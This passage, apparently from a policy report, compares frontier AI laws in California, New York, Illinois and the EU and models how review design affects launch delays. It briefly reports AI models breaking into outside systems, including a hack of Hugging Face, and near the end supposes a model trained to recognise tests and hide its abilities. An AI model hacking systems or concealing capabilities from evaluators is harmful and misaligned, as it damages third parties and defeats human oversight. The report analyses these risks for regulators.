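| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties, which lawmakers reduced in 2026 | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

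S.B. 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer's published framework must cover, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum strength for that protection. A company at SL2 on RAND's scale, which cannot reliably stop its own employees from stealing weights, could describe its defences accurately and comply.

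The penalties are also small. Legislators cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At its May 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic earned $1 million every 11 minutes. Bad publicity after a violation would probably cost a large developer more than the fine.

New York's law started out stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they replaced a test based on the cost of computation with the $500 million revenue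 test.

New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write regulations, so it can respond to new risks without waiting for legislators. California's legislators considered giving their attorney general a similar power over the law's definitions but dropped the idea. A state department can only recommend changes to those definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). New York's approach suits a technology that changes every few months but leaves developers less certain about what the law will require next year.

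Illinois modeled S.B. 315, enacted in mid-2026, on the California and New York laws (KPMG, 2026). It goes further by requiring outside evaluation, whereas those laws only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

The European Commission has also tried to make the EU's rules less burdensome. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of them by up to 16 months. The proposal did little for frontier developers, because their duties under the separate rules for general-purpose models already applied.

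### The first year of California's law

S.B. 53 was meant both to reduce AI's risks and to produce evidence about them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose their evidence, and gives officials some ways to check it.

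The Carnegie study is mainly a guide to implementing S.B. 53 and does not measure how much the law improved safety. It concludes that the law is a critical first step and that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. The risks had become more concrete in the meantime, because models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports.

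The clearest test of S.B. 53, California's AI safety law, was the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter S.B. 1047.

The reason is probably how the law defines an incident. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) puts unauthorised access to weights first in its list of "critical safety incidents", but legislators limited this and several other kinds of incident to those that cause harm. If a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to tell California, because nobody would yet have been hurt. Removing this condition for stolen weights would improve security a good deal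 without causing delay, since the developer would only have to send a report.

In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside AI auditors, then ordered state agencies to speed up their work on them. But the laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state has until May 2027 to publish criteria for the new auditors, and a compulsory register of all AI auditors won't start until 2029.

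The recommendations that followed on 18 November would go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also limit the use of AI to build its successors. Testing throughout training might delay a launch less than one long review at the end, because the developer would learn about problems when they are easier to fix.

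These proposals need legislation. Moses notes that California's bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold in a year, so a law could be out of date before it took effect.

### Covering only the largest developers

One way to limit drag is to regulate only a handful of companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating by company rather than by model. Its sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would apply to all the company's risky activities, including how it protects research secrets and vets staff.

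Their main objection to computation thresholds is that training computation is an increasingly poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming because it used more computation on each question. Training computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the generation of artificial training data. Two states could decide differently, and companies could design their training to stay just under the limit.

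Spending is easier to measure and changes more slowly. It is also a better test than revenue for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sells little. A company that spends $2 billion a year on research and earns nothing would escape the heaviest duties in California and New York, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it.

A spending rule can miss dangerous models that cost little to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that automated research could reduce the computation that training requires. If it does, a developer might one day reach the frontier for much less than $1 billion. Someone who steals a model or modifies one with published weights also spends almost nothing on research. The rule therefore needs a backup, such as the EU AI Office's power to pick out smaller models that pose a high risk.

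Banking and insurance offer some support for the idea, because American regulators already set many duties by a company's size and type. Drug regulators approve each product separately, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. A safe financial product, they argue, can become risky overnight if the bank behind it changes how it operates. An AI service is more like the financial product, but this is an argument by analogy, and no government has tried the exact rule they propose. Ball advised the Trump administration after writing the paper and now works at OpenAI, which the rule would cover.

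Such a rule helps mainly by sparing smaller companies the work and leaving the regulator with fewer cases. A frontier developer still has to do all the work.

### Accepting another government's checks

Under mutual recognition, a developer that meets one government's requirements is treated as having met another's. OpenAI asked California for this in 2025, and S.B. 53 includes a narrow version for incident reports. KPMG notes that the state laws include an option to defer to federal rules, though it is unclear whether this would protect those laws from a federal challenge.

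Recognition saves little where companies can follow the strictest rule. A developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours meets California's, New York's and the EU's deadlines, and can send much the same report to all three. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If so, three large states could in effect set a national rule without a formal agreement.

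It can save much more time where a government has to examine the model itself, because a second country's testers can add weeks to the wait.

But companies may then seek the most lenient government, and the others would inherit its mistakes. Two teams of testers can also find different problems, so dropping one loses information. A good agreement would cover only equivalent tests, require the testers to share their results, and let either government repeat a test when it has a specific reason to doubt the result. American and British testers could try this with hacking tests, where their interests overlap most. Such an agreement would not suit S.B. 53's duty to publish a safety framework, because secret federal tests don't inform the public.

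### Time limits on review

A deadline limits how long a review can take and lets a developer plan its launch. The June 2026 order caps the government's early access at 30 days, but the arrangement is voluntary and the order does not specify what happens if officials still have concerns after that.

The best evidence that deadlines work comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviewed new drugs faster after Congress gave it both firm deadlines and more money. A deadline without the extra money could easily reduce security.

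Suppose an agency has two teams of testers, a thorough review takes one team 30 days, and five developers submit models on the same day. Without a deadline, the agency finishes two reviews on day 30, two on day 60 and the last on day 90. With a 30-day deadline, all five developers launch on time, but the checks are much weaker because the agency has only 60 team-days to divide among the models, or 12 each instead of 30.

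What happens when an agency misses a review deadline matters as much as how long the deadline is. If silence counts as approval, a dangerous model can reach the public because a tester was ill or the agency had lost staff. But the agency has little reason to hurry if silence counts as refusal. A reasonable compromise would let the developer go ahead unless officials give written reasons for a single short extension. Officials would still need a separate emergency power for a model that looked dangerous.

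### Publishing the criteria

Developers can fix problems earlier if they know what reviewers will look for. They can run similar tests during training, when changes don't disrupt customers, and they can challenge a decision that departs from the published criteria. Clear rules also take less effort to follow. A security manager who handles classified government work told Mitch and colleagues that detailed, unambiguous standards made compliance easier.

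The main objection to publishing criteria is that they can help both foreign attackers and developers who want to cheat. The same objection justifies the June order's classified tests.

Officials can avoid much of this by publishing the standard and keeping the test questions secret. For example, they could announce that a model needs extra safeguards if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and say how many successful attempts would count. Testers would use private networks and change them for every review, so developers would know what the test covers but not which networks it uses.

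There is little direct evidence from frontier models, because the US government has kept its threshold classified. The state laws require companies to publish criteria, but each company chooses its own. Under California's November recommendations, the state would choose them instead, which would make it harder for a developer to lower its standards when a rival overtakes it.

### Setting goals instead of steps

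A prescriptive rule specifies which security measures a company must use, and an outcome rule specifies what those measures must achieve. American rules for chemical plants took the second approach: they set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each plant decide how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university laboratory that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks and guards on one building would work better.

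The same flexibility could save AI researchers a lot of time. A rule that caps outgoing data can make a researcher wait weeks to export records of a model's internal activity. If the rule instead required the company to stop anyone from copying the weights, the company could let the researcher analyse the records inside its network, or approve a single transfer after checking that it contained no weights.

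When a rule sets only a goal, it is hard to prove that a company has met it. A chemical plant can detect theft by counting its stock, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. An inspector would have to judge the company's plan, and two inspectors might disagree. A company could also use the extra freedom to spend too little on security. Prescribed steps are easier to check, though they can encourage companies to complete them without thinking about how an attacker would get in.

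Even flexible rules go out of date. When federal reviewers examined the chemical programme in 2020, it had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants found the guidance irrelevant. This problem would be far worse in AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, supports starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

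Mitch and colleagues would combine the two methods. Every covered developer would have to adopt a list of basic controls, which for companies at the frontier would be roughly equivalent to SL3 on RAND's scale. Outcome rules would cover the strongest protections against foreign states. This seems sensible because experts largely agree on the basic measures and disagree most about those that slow research the most.

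### One model under two kinds of review

Suppose a developer has finished a model that must pass a 30-day government review, and the developer does not know the criteria. The model has a 30% chance of failing. If it fails, the developer takes 20 days to fix it, and a second review, which it always passes, takes another 30 days. The developer then waits 30 days if the model passes the first review and 80 if it fails, or 45 days on average.

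Now suppose the government publishes its criteria and limits a second review to ten days. The developer tests the model against the criteria beforehand and catches two-thirds of the failures, so only one model in ten fails the official review.

| | Secret criteria | Published criteria and a ten-day limit on a second review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing the first review | 30% | 10% |
| Wait if the model passes | 30 days | 30 days |
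| Wait if it fails | 80 days | 60 days |
| Average wait after the model is finished | 45 days | 33 days |
| Average time spent on earlier fixes | None | 4 days |
| Average total delay | 45 days | 37 days |

The change saves eight days on average, six from publishing the criteria and two from the shorter second review. For a model that would earn $10 billion a year, eight days are worth about $219 million in sales, or $44 million if customers would otherwise have spent 80% of that money on an older model.

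Published criteria also make the launch date more predictable for the developer. To be 90% sure of meeting an announced date, it would have to set that date 80 days after finishing the model if the criteria were secret, but only 30 days after if they were published.

If the developer uses the criteria to remove dangerous abilities or strengthen safeguards, the public is at least as safe as before. But if it trains the model to recognise the test and hide what it can do, more dangerous models will pass. The testers would therefore need to keep their questions secret and sometimes give the model unfamiliar tasks.

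A spending threshold would still cover this developer, but might free testers who would otherwise be busy with smaller companies. If British testers insisted on their own three-week review afterwards, the average delay would rise from 37 days to 58, and mutual recognition would prevent that increase. An outcome rule would help if the model had failed only because the developer protected it in an unusual way, since the developer could show that its method worked instead of spending 20 days replacing it.

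Starting the review earlier could save more time than any of these changes. If government testers began 20 days before the developer finished its own final checks, a model that passed would wait 10 days instead of 30. The developer might change the model after the testers have examined it, so the testers would need to repeat their most important tests on the final version.
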